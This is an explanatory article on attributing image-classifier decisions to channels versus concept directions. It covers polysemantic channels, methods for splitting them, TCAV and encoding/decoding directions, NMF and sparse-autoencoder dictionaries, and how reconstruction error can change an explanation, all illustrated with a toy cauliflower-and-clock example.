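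In an early test of Grad-CAM's maps, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and recorded how the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the maps' values was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was better than the 0.208 for class activation mapping but still low, and the test doesn't show whether channels shared by several concepts were the cause.

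Park and colleagues also expect crowded concepts to make gradients change sharply between nearby inputs, while many attribution methods assume that gradients are stable. Mixing alone does not have this effect, since the gradient in the linear handcart example is (1, −1) for every picture. The argument is stronger when later layers use thresholds to separate the concepts. In the example from Black and colleagues, a channel computes ReLU(A + B − 1) to detect a car wheel from two mixed channels. When A and B are both 1, the output is 1, but gradient × input scores each of them 1, for a total of 2. When A + B is just below 1, both scores are zero. Park and colleagues report no Grad-CAM maps or gradient measurements, so how often this disturbs real heatmaps is an open question.

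They propose attributing decisions to the features of a sparse autoencoder, and found more features than channels that were specific to one class. But the autoencoder had 3,866 active features and the network had 512 channels, so there were more chances to find class-specific features. The autoencoder also left 72% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Many of its features might be easier to name than channels, but a large part of a decision could depend on activity that the features don't capture.

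### What a channel's score is still good for

The channel scores in the handcart example are correct. Channel 1 added 1.6 to the score, and removing it took 1.6 away. This information is useful for shrinking a network or finding the parts that a decision depends on, since neither task requires naming the channels. The error comes from the name "clock", so a better way of choosing names might avoid some of it.

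Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues choose a channel's example pictures separately for each class, by how relevant the channel is to that class. Filter 457 of VGG-16 matters most for strawberries, ambulances and hens. Looking at each class separately makes it easier to see that the filter responds to red berries, red stripes and the red flesh on a hen's head. For filter 361, the examples for "puma" show whiskers and those for the watermarked classes show lettering. Someone explaining a picture of a puma can then describe the filter's contribution correctly without splitting the filter.

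This separates uses that belong to different classes, but it can't separate two concepts that serve the same class. It would make matters worse for the handcart picture, because the pictures in which channel 1 is most relevant to the class "wall clock" contain clocks, so they would seem to confirm the wrong name. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues also caution that the top examples for a polysemantic channel may all show just one of its concepts.

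The method also depends on the layers above the channel. If the class score is a weighted sum of channels, a channel's relevance to a class is its activation times a fixed weight. Ranking all pictures by relevance then gives the same order for every class with a positive weight. The top-ranked examples can differ between these classes only if the researcher restricts the search to pictures of one class, or if later nonlinearities make the channel's effect depend on what else is in the picture.

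A channel's heatmap is a better safeguard. For channel 1 it would fall on the cauliflower, and anyone who looked there for a clock would notice the mistake. CRP can also add up a channel's relevance within a chosen region. Channel 2's score of −2.2 would then split into −1.2 on the cauliflower and −1 on the wheel, and adding both channels' scores within each region would give the correct concept scores, +0.4 and −1. This works only to the extent that the concepts occupy different regions. The colour, texture and shape of a bird's breast all lie in the same region, so the heatmap cannot divide a channel's score among them.

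## Can a channel that mixes concepts be split?

In the handcart picture, channel 1 received a score of +1.6 under the name "clock", although a cauliflower had activated it. One possible fix is to split the channel into a clock part and a cauliflower part, each with its own name and score, and keep using channels as the units of explanation. Several research groups have tried this by looking for clusters among the pictures that activate a channel most.

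### Sorting the pictures behind one channel

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with 2,048 channels. They averaged each channel over all positions in each image, then picked the 100 images with the highest average for one channel. They clustered these images by their 2,048 channel averages, discarded outliers and clusters of fewer than five images, and took the mean of each remaining cluster, scaled to length 1. Each mean is a direction in the layer's activation space, meant to represent one of the channel's concepts.

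The top images for channel 35 showed apples, sports and three net-like patterns. The method produced one direction for apples and one for sports, and dropped the nets because there were too few. It produced a single direction for channel 16, which responds to elliptical shapes, and two for channel 1, one for underwater scenes and one for scuba divers. When the researchers let the algorithm merge groups that were further apart, it produced only one direction for channel 1. The number of concepts found in a channel therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

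Eight people, three of them experts, looked at images for these directions. They always picked out the image that didn't belong, and they agreed with the suggested names 97% of the time. The test was small and didn't include images for the original channels as a comparison. The clean-up also removed 48 of the 100 images that most activate channel 35, so its two directions describe only the tidier half of them.

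These directions also aren't parts of channel 35. Each has weights across the whole layer, so the apple direction can pick up anything apple pictures share, such as leaves, even when that feature is unrelated to channel 35. The direction's score therefore doesn't show how much of channel 35's score came from apples.

In *PURE* (2024), Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues instead group the pictures by what made the channel active. They treat the activation A_k of channel k as the output to explain, and score each channel i in the layer below by gradient × input:

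R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i.

Suppose a mixed channel adds up the activations of three lower channels, which detect glowing bars, pale lumps and strong contrast. A picture of a digital clock gives these lower channels activations of (4, 0, 3), and a picture of a cauliflower gives them (0, 4, 3). The mixed channel's activation is 7 for both pictures, but the lower channels' scores show that 4 of the 7 comes from glowing bars for the clock and from pale lumps for the cauliflower. A table behind the clock would activate other lower channels, but they would score zero because the mixed channel doesn't use them.

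Dreyer and colleagues compute these scores for a channel's top 100 images and use them to sort the images into a preset number of groups, usually two. Each group defines a "virtual" neuron. For a new image, they compute the scores again and assign the channel's activation to the nearest group.

They compared grouping by scores with grouping by activations in the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the channel, then used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Grouping by scores gave tighter, better separated groups in all three networks. In ResNet-101, the groups were nearly as good as those from running DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, on the crops. Activations can mislead because they also reflect objects unrelated to the channel. For example, one channel responds to vegetation on the horizon,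 but the activations for its top images also differed because of airplanes and boats.

Dreyer and colleagues ran no test with people, and CLIP isn't always a reliable guide to which images belong together. Channel 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills. The researchers ask whether a split should follow visual differences or differences the model uses. The second makes more sense for attribution, because a channel's score depends on what the model computes.

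Splitting was especially helpful for a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels, including one that responds to printed letters and orcas. *PURE* concludes that most channels are fairly monosemantic, but O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing in most of the Inception V3 channels they analysed. The two studies used different networks and criteria, so neither settles how common mixing is. Two groups were too few for some channels, such as channel 1177, which seems to have three meanings.

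The virtual neurons divide up pictures rather than the activation within a picture. If a clock and a cauliflower in the same picture both contributed to a channel's activation, the method would assign all of it to one group. The network also has no separate clock channel that a researcher could switch off.

### Building the split into the network

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) replace a mixed channel with new channels that are part of the network. They first look for channels that are relevant to two classes. They count a channel as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total gradient × input score for that class in more than 75% of the class's training images.

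A channel that is relevant to two classes may still represent one concept, such as a snout shared by two breeds of dog. To check, Hesse and colleagues look at the layer below. For each class t, they calculate an average relevance vector, ARV(t), which lists how much each lower channel contributed to the channel's activation, averaged over the training images of that class. They call the channel "γ-polysemantic" for classes t₁ and t₂ if

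cos(ARV(t₁), ARV(t₂)) < γ, with γ = 0.5.

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the toy example, the vectors for clocks and cauliflowers are (4, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 3). Their dot product is 9 and each has length 5, so the cosine is 9/25 = 0.36 and the channel counts as mixed.

Channel 1660 of ResNet-50, for example, is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". The cosine for this pair of classes is 0.47, just below the threshold γ of 0.5, so the channel barely counts as mixed. Hesse and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, then checked γ against WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Almost all the pairs of classes with a cosine below 0.5 had very different meanings.

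The next step is to make three copies of the channel and remove some of their incoming connections. The first copy loses its connection to lower channel i if

ρ · ARV(t₂)_i > ARV(t₁)_i,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1, so it loses the connections that matter clearly more for the second class. An automatic search chooses the ρ that best separates the two classes on training images. The second copy loses the connections that matter more for the first class. The third copy, called the residual channel, loses both sets and keeps only the shared connections.

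In the toy example with ρ = 0.5, the first copy computes bars + contrast, the second computes lumps + contrast, and the residual channel computes contrast alone. Both copies include contrast, so the network subtracts the residual channel to reconstruct the original channel.

| Picture | First copy | Second copy | Residual | First + second − residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
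| Cauliflower | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The later layers receive the same value as before, so the split doesn't change any prediction. This works only if the network applies the ReLU after recombining the three channels. The original channel's gradient × input score also divides among the three channels in proportion to their values, with the residual counted negatively. In the toy example, the second copy would receive some credit even for a clock, because both copies use contrast.

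Hesse and colleagues measured how much of this overlap remains in ResNet-50. They split every γ-polysemantic channel in the penultimate layer and tested the results on new images from the two relevant classes. The table gives each new channel's average activation as a percentage of the original channel's.

| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 114% | −9% | 0% |
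| Second concept | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The split separates the two concepts clearly. Each new channel responds about as strongly as the original to its own concept and slightly negatively to the other. The residual is close to zero, so an explanation can usually leave it out. If the three channels reproduce the original exactly, each row should add up to 100% after subtracting the residual, but the rows add up to 105% and 104%. Hesse and colleagues don't explain this small difference.

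The image patches that most strongly activated channel 1660 showed both clocks and cauliflowers. After the split, the top patches for each new channel came from only one of the two classes. Generated images gave a similar result, although the clock channel's image still contained faint cauliflower patterns. Hesse and colleagues suspect that these patterns come from connections that both new channels kept.

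The method separates only two concepts at a time. The researchers expect that repeating it would separate more, but they didn't test this. It also relies on class labels, so it can't separate two concepts that appear in the same class, such as a clock's digits and its plastic case. The measurements cover only images from the two classes in which the original channel was relevant, so they don't show how the new channels respond to images from other classes.

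Hesse and colleagues also tested only the penultimate layer, because they suspected channels there would be easier to split. This is plausible, since Gupta and Kumar, using their own index, found more distinct, nameable groups in later layers. Channels that combine edges or textures in earlier layers may not divide as neatly by class.

### Later versions of the split

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Hesse also worked on, removes the need for class labels and the limit of two concepts. For each channel, it collects the image positions where the channel is most active and calculates how much each lower channel contributed there. A clustering algorithm then determines the number of groups.

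The method creates one subunit for each group and divides the original channel's incoming weights among them. If a lower channel clearly matters most to one group, that group's subunit gets the full weight. Otherwise, the subunits share it equally. In the toy example, each subunit gets half the contrast weight, so a clock gives the two subunits activations of 5.5 and 1.5. The subunits' activations always add up to the original activation, and the method doesn't need a residual channel.

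Bağcı and colleagues tested splitting channels on the 768 outputs of the last feed-forward block in a DINOv2 model. Similarity among the images that most activated a unit, measured with the model's own activations, rose from 36.2% to 64.9%, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Splitting the weights at random did much worse, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more units.

A harder test measures how well one named concept predicts a unit's activation across all images, including those that activate it weakly. The average correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.34, but one concept still predicts only a small part of a typical subunit's activation. In ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, the top images became more similar but the correlation barely rose, from 0.182 to 0.185.

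In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting is also useful for prediction. They started with a classifier that calculates each class's score from at most five features in its final layer, each with a weight of 1. This design rules out superposition in those features, but they still found some that mixed concepts. To split these features, they looked at which ReLUs were on and off when each feature was active. This on-off pattern identifies the polytope containing the activation, so the method resembles Black and colleagues' proposal to treat groups of polytopes as the units of meaning.

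On a dataset of birds and cars, the method correctly split every feature used for both into bird concepts and car concepts, without concept labels. Norrenbrock and colleagues then connected each class only to the concepts it needed, so a bird could no longer raise a car's score through a shared feature.

They measured the effect by having the classifier return a set of possible classes, large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. On ImageNet, at a rate of 88%, the sets were 66% as large after the split as before. This is good evidence that the mixing had interfered with predictions and wasn't just a problem with naming. But the new connections change what the classifier computes, so the split concepts explain the new classifier's decisions rather than the old one's.

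### Training concepts onto the axes

A researcher who can retrain a network can try to prevent mixing instead of repairing it. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a layer's batch normalisation with a step that puts chosen concepts on chosen axes. For an activation vector z with mean μ, the step computes

QᵀW(z − μ).

The matrix W "whitens" the activations, which means it removes the correlations between channels and gives each channel the same variance. The activations stay white under any rotation, so the researchers can choose a rotation Q that gives images of each concept high values on that concept's own axis. Training alternates between improving this alignment and improving classification.

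Accuracy on 365 kinds of scene changed by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues also divided the similarity between images of different concepts by the similarity between images of the same concept. This ratio was 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. Training a standard network to recognise the same concepts as an extra task reduced the ratio only to 0.85, so teaching a network to distinguish concepts isn't enough to give them separate directions.

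The method needs labelled images for every concept, and the main experiments placed only three or seven concepts on axes at once, which left most axes without names. Removing all correlations can also be too strict, because some concepts, such as airplanes and sky, naturally occur together. Chen and colleagues suggest letting related concepts share a group of axes. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) adapts the method to concepts that form a hierarchy.

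Assigning a concept to an axis doesn't guarantee that the axis represents it. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, so a white boat on a blue sea might activate it too. Because the method retrains the network, it can't explain decisions the original network made.

### When a concept uses many channels

Even a perfect split of every channel would not fully solve the attribution problem, because one concept's effect can be spread across several channels. In the handcart picture, the cauliflower's effect would still be divided between part of channel 1 and part of channel 2. To find its total effect, someone would have to recognise that both parts correspond to the cauliflower.

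Bağcı and colleagues note that their method can create this kind of duplication because it splits each unit separately. One of their experiments suggests how widely a concept can spread. They tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from the descriptions of photographs produced by the model LLaVA-OneVision. They ranked the subunits by how much each contributed to the model's answer "yes" when it was asked whether the object was present.

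Switching off the subunits responsible for the top 20% of the positive contributions removed the object from only 10.8% of descriptions. Switching off every subunit with a positive contribution removed the object from 69.1%, but the descriptions kept only 56.3% of the other objects they had mentioned. Doing the same with the original units removed the object from 18.9% of descriptions. Splitting the units made the intervention much more effective, but the evidence for an object was still spread over many subunits.

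Hesse and colleagues' selection rule could miss a concept spread across many channels. In a layer with 2,048 channels, the average share of a class score is about 0.05% per channel, so the 3% threshold is roughly 60 times the average. A concept that supplied 40% of a class score through 40 channels, at 1% each, would not make any of them a candidate. O'Mahony and colleagues' method produces directions that combine many channels, but it can find a concept only if the concept appears often enough among the starting channel's top images. Dictionaries learned for a whole layer avoid this restriction because they don't start from any one channel.

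## How is a decision attributed to a direction instead of a channel?

When the layers above are linear, a concept with direction d_k and strength s_k contributes s_k (w · d_k) to a class score with weights w. In the handcart picture, the directions and strengths were given, so we could calculate contributions of +0.4 for the cauliflower and −1 for the wheel. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate the directions and strengths. Some start from pictures that people have labelled with a concept. Others look for directions that can together rebuild the layer's activations, and name them afterwards.

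### Directions from labelled pictures

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). To find the CAV for stripes, they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the network up to a chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights form a vector v at right angles to the boundary between the sets, pointing towards the striped side. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to find a CAV.

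Their method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), scales v to length 1 and measures how fast a class score h rises as the activations a move along it:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which this directional derivative is positive:

TCAV = |{x in the class : S(x) > 0}| / |{x in the class}|.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields some vector v. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier that produces v many times, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds.

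A TCAV score describes a whole class and records only the sign of a concept's effect. In the toy layer, the class "wall clock" has weights (1, −1), so one unit of clock raises the class score by 1 and one unit of cauliflower raises it by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Because the class score is linear, these slopes are the same for every picture, whether or not it contains a cauliflower, and both concepts get a perfect TCAV score of 1. To explain a single decision, the slope must be multiplied by the concept's strength in that picture, which has to be read from the activations.

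### Reading a concept and writing it

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that the concept adds to the activations. Suppose the pictures contain cauliflowers and wheels in all combinations, but no clocks. Wheels change channel 2, so a classifier detects cauliflowers best by ignoring that channel. Its direction is (1, 0), although a cauliflower adds (0.8, 0.6).

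The slope of the "wall clock" score along the classifier's direction is 1, which is five times the true effect of a unit of cauliflower. For a class with weights (1, −2), the slope would even have the wrong sign. A unit of cauliflower lowers that class's score by 0.4, but the slope along (1, 0) is +1, so TCAV would count the influence as positive for every picture.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated this problem in trained networks in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022). They call anything in the activations unrelated to the concept a distractor, and propose predicting each channel's activation from the concept label instead of predicting the label from the activations. With yes-or-no labels, the resulting direction points along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. In the toy layer, the wheels cancel out, which leaves (0.8, 0.6).

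One experiment tested both kinds of direction on pictures of artificial birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, while the other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part. The difference-based directions produced the strongest possible TCAV scores in all three networks (VGG16, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18), while directions from classifiers did so only in ResNet18. For some pictures in VGG16, noise in the classifier's weights made wings seem to count against the class they defined.

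Pahde and colleagues also tried to make networks ignore a false clue, a timestamp they had added to some pictures of melanoma. They retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp's direction. In VGG16, the share of relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference-based direction, but only to 54–60% with directions from four kinds of classifier. In ResNet18, the share fell only from 30% to 28%, and accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 84% to 76%.

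The difference of averages has its own weakness, which is that it can mix concepts that occur together. Suppose half the cauliflowers sit on handcarts, with a wheel at strength 1, and no other picture has a wheel. The difference for a cauliflower of strength 1 is then (0.8, 1.1), so the cauliflower's direction includes part of the wheel's. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work, and still recommend classifiers for deciding whether a concept is present.

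Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use both directions. The encoding direction s is what the concept adds to the activations, and the decoding direction r is what one multiplies the activations by to read the concept's strength. With a single distractor d, the activations are

a = αs + βd,

where α is the strength of the concept and β that of the distractor. If r · d = 0 and r · s = 1, then r · a = α, so the distractor no longer affects the reading. For the cauliflower, with the wheel as distractor, r is (1.25, 0). Applied to the handcart activations (1.6, 2.2), it gives the correct strength, 2. The table shows what happens to the attribution for "wall clock" when someone uses a single direction for both jobs.

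| Direction for the strength | Direction for the effect | Strength | Effect per unit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (0.8, 0.6) | Encoding (0.8, 0.6) | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Decoding (1.25, 0) | Decoding (1.25, 0) | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Decoding (1.25, 0) | Encoding (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Only the last row is right. In the first row, the wheel inflates the strength, and in the second, the effect is for a change that no cauliflower would cause.

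Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the pairs without labels. They train a set of detectors so that each image patch activates only a few, and then estimate each encoding direction from how the activations vary with the detector's reading r · a:

s = cov[a, r · a] / var[r · a].

The estimate uses only patches that contain the concept. Otherwise, mutually exclusive concepts such as cars and trees would distort it, since a patch with more of one tends to have less of the other. Training also pushes each decoding direction towards a right angle with every other concept's encoding direction. A further step moves the activations to a point where all the detectors are uncertain and rewards detectors for which the network's prediction is also uncertain there.

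For networks that average the last layer over positions, concept i then contributes (w · s_i)(α_i − α_i⁰) at each patch, where α_i is the concept's strength there and α_i⁰ is its strength in an artificial activation that favors neither class. Together, these contributions account for the difference between the two class scores, except for a correction for imperfect training and an unexplained residual, neither of which belongs to any concept.

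To check the pairs, Doumanoglou and colleagues changed images to raise a detector's reading and measured which way the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the estimated encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that movement. In ResNet18, the 512 channels matched 204 different Broden concepts, while 512 learned directions matched 269. But directions that are easier to name don't always affect the output more. ResNet18's predictions were slightly less sensitive to the learned directions than to channels, averaging 0.63 against 0.69, although in VGG16 the order was reversed, at 0.90 against 0.87.

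Linear reading also can't isolate every concept when concepts outnumber channels. If clocks can appear in the pictures too, the cauliflower's decoding direction must be at right angles to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only (0, 0) satisfies this, and it gives zero for every picture. A method for such cases has to consider the concepts together and use some assumption about which combinations are likely.

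### Directions learned from the activations

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several ways of finding directions without labels solve the same problem under different constraints. Put the activations of n pictures or patches into a matrix A, with one row for each and one column for each channel. The methods look for

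A ≈ ZDᵀ,

where each column of D is a direction and each row of Z lists the strengths of those directions in one picture or patch. D is the dictionary. The constraints differ as follows.

| Method | Constraint | Effect in the toy layer |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | One direction per activation | The cauliflower and wheel become one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions at right angles | Clock and cauliflower, 37 degrees apart, cannot both have their true directions |
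| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers in Z or D | Concepts can add to a channel but never lower it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Few active features at a time | The cauliflower and wheel can combine, if few other features are active |

PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. It can therefore miss a dog's head when every picture in the set shows one. But it rebuilds activations more accurately than the other linear methods with the same number of directions. In the last layer of ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues measured relative errors of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. They consider NMF a good compromise, partly because its directions changed less than PCA's when they repeated the extraction on different pictures.

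*CRAFT* applies NMF to one class at a time. It takes all the pictures that the network assigns to the class, including mistakes, and cuts them into crops. It averages each channel over each crop, puts the averages in A, and solves

min ½‖A − ZDᵀ‖², with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For a new picture, it keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best rebuild the activations. The crops with the highest strength show what a direction might represent. If they are hard to interpret, the method takes the top 10% and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer, where the ingredients may still be separate.

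In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT's two most influential directions represented dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

NMF allows no negative numbers, which suits layers that end in a ReLU. Colin and colleagues chose it over sparse autoencoders because an autoencoder can learn directions with negative weights, which cannot occur in such a layer. NMF doesn't work directly on EfficientNet, whose nonlinearity allows negative activations.

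### The two halves of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one network to read the strengths and a set of directions to rebuild the activations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give a standard form, which in the notation used here is

s = σ(E(a − b)),  â = Σ_k s_k d_k + b.

E is the encoder, b a learned constant vector and σ a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The directions d_k make up the decoder, and there are usually many more of them than channels. Training reduces

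‖a − â‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty),

where λ sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features. The original penalty is the sum of the strengths, Σ_k |s_k|. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the K strongest features and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies such a limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

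For instance, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on patch vectors of 768 numbers. With a penalty on average feature strength, the autoencoder explained 99.78% of the variance in activations from new images.

Each row of E is a decoding direction and each d_k an encoding direction, so an SAE allows the two to differ. But a one-step encoder cannot recover the concept strengths in the toy layer perfectly. For the cauliflower feature to give the correct value for a lone cauliflower of any strength, its encoder weights (e₁, e₂) must satisfy 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂ = 1. At least one weight must then be positive, so the feature also responds to a lone clock or a lone wheel. As in the pentagon example, a threshold would suppress these false responses but miss faint cauliflowers.

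Dictionary features also need names, and the images that activate a feature most can suggest the wrong one, as they can for channels. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a texture feature and a colour feature may be active in the same places. Its method moves the activations along a feature's decoder direction and turns the result back into an image to show what the direction adds. In vision transformers, the patch where a feature is active may not contain the cause of the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "roaring face" feature that depends on eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

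### From strengths to scores

Once a dictionary is in place, the chain rule gives the attribution. Raising s_k by one unit moves the rebuilt activations by d_k. If g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, the class score changes at the rate g · d_k, and gradient × input for the feature is

R_k = s_k (g · d_k).

This is the concept contribution from the handcart table, with estimated strengths and directions in place of known ones. The dictionary rarely rebuilds the activations exactly, however. With an error e = a − â, the full account is

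g · a = Σ_k s_k (g · d_k) + g · b + g · e.

The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores over the layer's channels. It equals the sum of the feature scores plus a term for the constant b and a term for the error. NMF also has an error term, but no b. As before, neither side includes any constant in the class score itself.

The error term is easy to leave out. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the activations as reconstruction plus error and then analyses only the reconstruction, arguing that a well-trained autoencoder captures the dominant structure. But the structure that dominates the activations may not dominate a decision. Suppose someone explains the handcart picture with a dictionary that has directions for clocks and cauliflowers but none for wheels. The best non-negative fit to the activations (1.6, 2.2) is the cauliflower direction at strength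 2.6, which gives (2.08, 1.56) and leaves an error of (−0.48, 0.64).

| Part of the activations | Contribution to "wall clock" |
|---|---|
| Clock, strength 0 | 0 |
| Cauliflower, strength 2.6 | +0.52 |
| Error | −1.12 |
| Total | −0.6 |

The error makes up only about 9% of the squared length of the activations, but it determines the sign of the class score. Anyone who looked only at the features would conclude that the picture counted in favour of "wall clock". High explained variance is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that the features explain the decision, so it would be safer to report the error's contribution to each decision.

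Gradient × input also depends on the layers above. Fel and colleagues proved that it is among the best possible scores for a dictionary in the penultimate layer, which is only a linear step from the class scores, according to three common tests of faithfulness. Gradients become noisier further down, so CRAFT uses Sobol indices instead. These measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying a concept's strength, including its interactions with other concepts. They don't require gradients, but they have no sign, so they don't show whether the concept raised or lowered the score.

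### One activation, two explanations

A dictionary can rebuild the activations perfectly and still give the wrong explanation. Even with the correct directions for clock, cauliflower and wheel, the handcart activations have more than one reading:

0·(1, 0) + 2·(0.8, 0.6) + 1·(0, 1) = (1.6, 2.2),

1.6·(1, 0) + 0·(0.8, 0.6) + 2.2·(0, 1) = (1.6, 2.2).

The order is clock, cauliflower, wheel. Both readings have zero error and two active concepts, so we can't choose between them by reconstruction or by the number of active features. But their attributions for "wall clock" are very different.

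| Strengths | Total strength | Clock | Cauliflower | Wheel | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1) | 3 | 0 | +0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| (1.6, 0, 2.2) | 3.8 | +1.6 | 0 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The second reading repeats the channel explanation, including the clock that isn't in the picture. Mixtures of the two readings also fit perfectly, with strengths (1.6 − 0.8t, t, 2.2 − 0.6t) for any cauliflower strength t between 0 and 2. The total strength, 3.8 − 0.4t, is smallest at t = 2, so a penalty on it selects the reading that matches the picture.

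The penalty does not lead to the correct reading for every picture. A photograph of a clock at strength 1.6 and a wheel at strength 2.2 would produce identical activations, and the same penalty would wrongly lead to a reading that includes a cauliflower. No method could distinguish the two photographs using this layer alone. The result also depends on the lengths of the directions. If the dictionary stored the cauliflower as (0.4, 0.3), its strength would have to be 4, which would raise the total for the correct reading to 5, and the penalty would favor the clock instead.

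CRAFT largely avoids this form of ambiguity because it uses far fewer directions than channels. As long as no direction is a combination of the others, the best strengths for a given dictionary are unique. But this doesn't determine which dictionary to use. In the toy layer, the two channel axes reconstruct every activation exactly, although neither represents a cauliflower. Doumanoglou and colleagues note that NMF reduces to the channel basis when it has as many directions as there are channels. Attribution to a direction therefore depends on the dictionary's assumptions, including how many directions to allow and what to penalise.

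CRAFT's separate dictionary for each class is another such assumption. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CRAFT to study a picture that scored highly for both basketball and volleyball, and each class had its own "floor" direction. The explanation didn't link the two directions, so it couldn't show that the same evidence supported both classes.

### Making the decision pass through the dictionary

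FaCT changes the network so that the error term cannot affect the decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert an SAE into the network and pass only its reconstruction â to the layers above. They use one dictionary for all classes.

To make the contributions add up exactly, they also need layers without constants. They use B-cos networks, in which a unit with a weight vector w of length 1 computes

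(w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

from its input x. The cosine makes the output larger when the input points the same way as the weights. For any particular input, one can treat the cosine factor as a fixed multiplier, so the unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs with no constant left over. A chain of such layers is also a weighted sum, with weights W̃ that depend on the input. If U_pk is the strength of feature k at position p, then

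class score = Σ_k Σ_p W̃_pk U_pk.

The inner sum is the feature's contribution. The autoencoder has no constants either, so the same calculation can continue down to the pixels and show which ones activated the feature.

As in a ReLU network, a feature's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. For example, a single B-cos unit with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 and an output of 5, to which the two inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second input to zero reduces the weighted sum to 1.8 and the cosine to 0.6, so the output becomes 1.08. This is a drop of 3.92, which is larger than the second input's contribution of 3.2.

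The explanation also describes the altered network rather than the original. If the handcart picture passed through the dictionary without wheels, its "wall clock" score would change from −0.6 to +0.52, and the cauliflower would account for all of the new score. Adding an autoencoder to B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than three percentage points. The altered networks therefore remain useful, but this doesn't show that they reach each decision for the same reasons as before. The dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 features, usually with between 16 and 32 active at each position.

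To test whether each feature stands for one thing, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used DINOv2 to compare the pixels that contributed to it in different pictures. They subtracted the similarity that random heatmaps would give. The average score in the last block of ResNet-50 was 0.37 for dictionary features and 0.09 for the B-cos network's channels. The dictionary features also scored higher than CRAFT's directions and the channels used by CRP. But CRAFT and CRP were tested on an ordinary ResNet-50 with other kinds of heatmap, so the dictionary may not account for the whole difference. In a small study, people also found FaCT's features easier to interpret than channels.

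A second test removed features in order of each method's importance scores, on eight pictures from each of 50 classes. Following FaCT's order made the class score and accuracy drop more steeply than following the order from gradients or Sobol indices for the same features. The comparison put Sobol indices at a disadvantage, because they require many altered copies of the activations. With thousands of features, the researchers could use only 4 sampling designs, compared with CRAFT's 32, and this still took more than 32,000 runs per picture.

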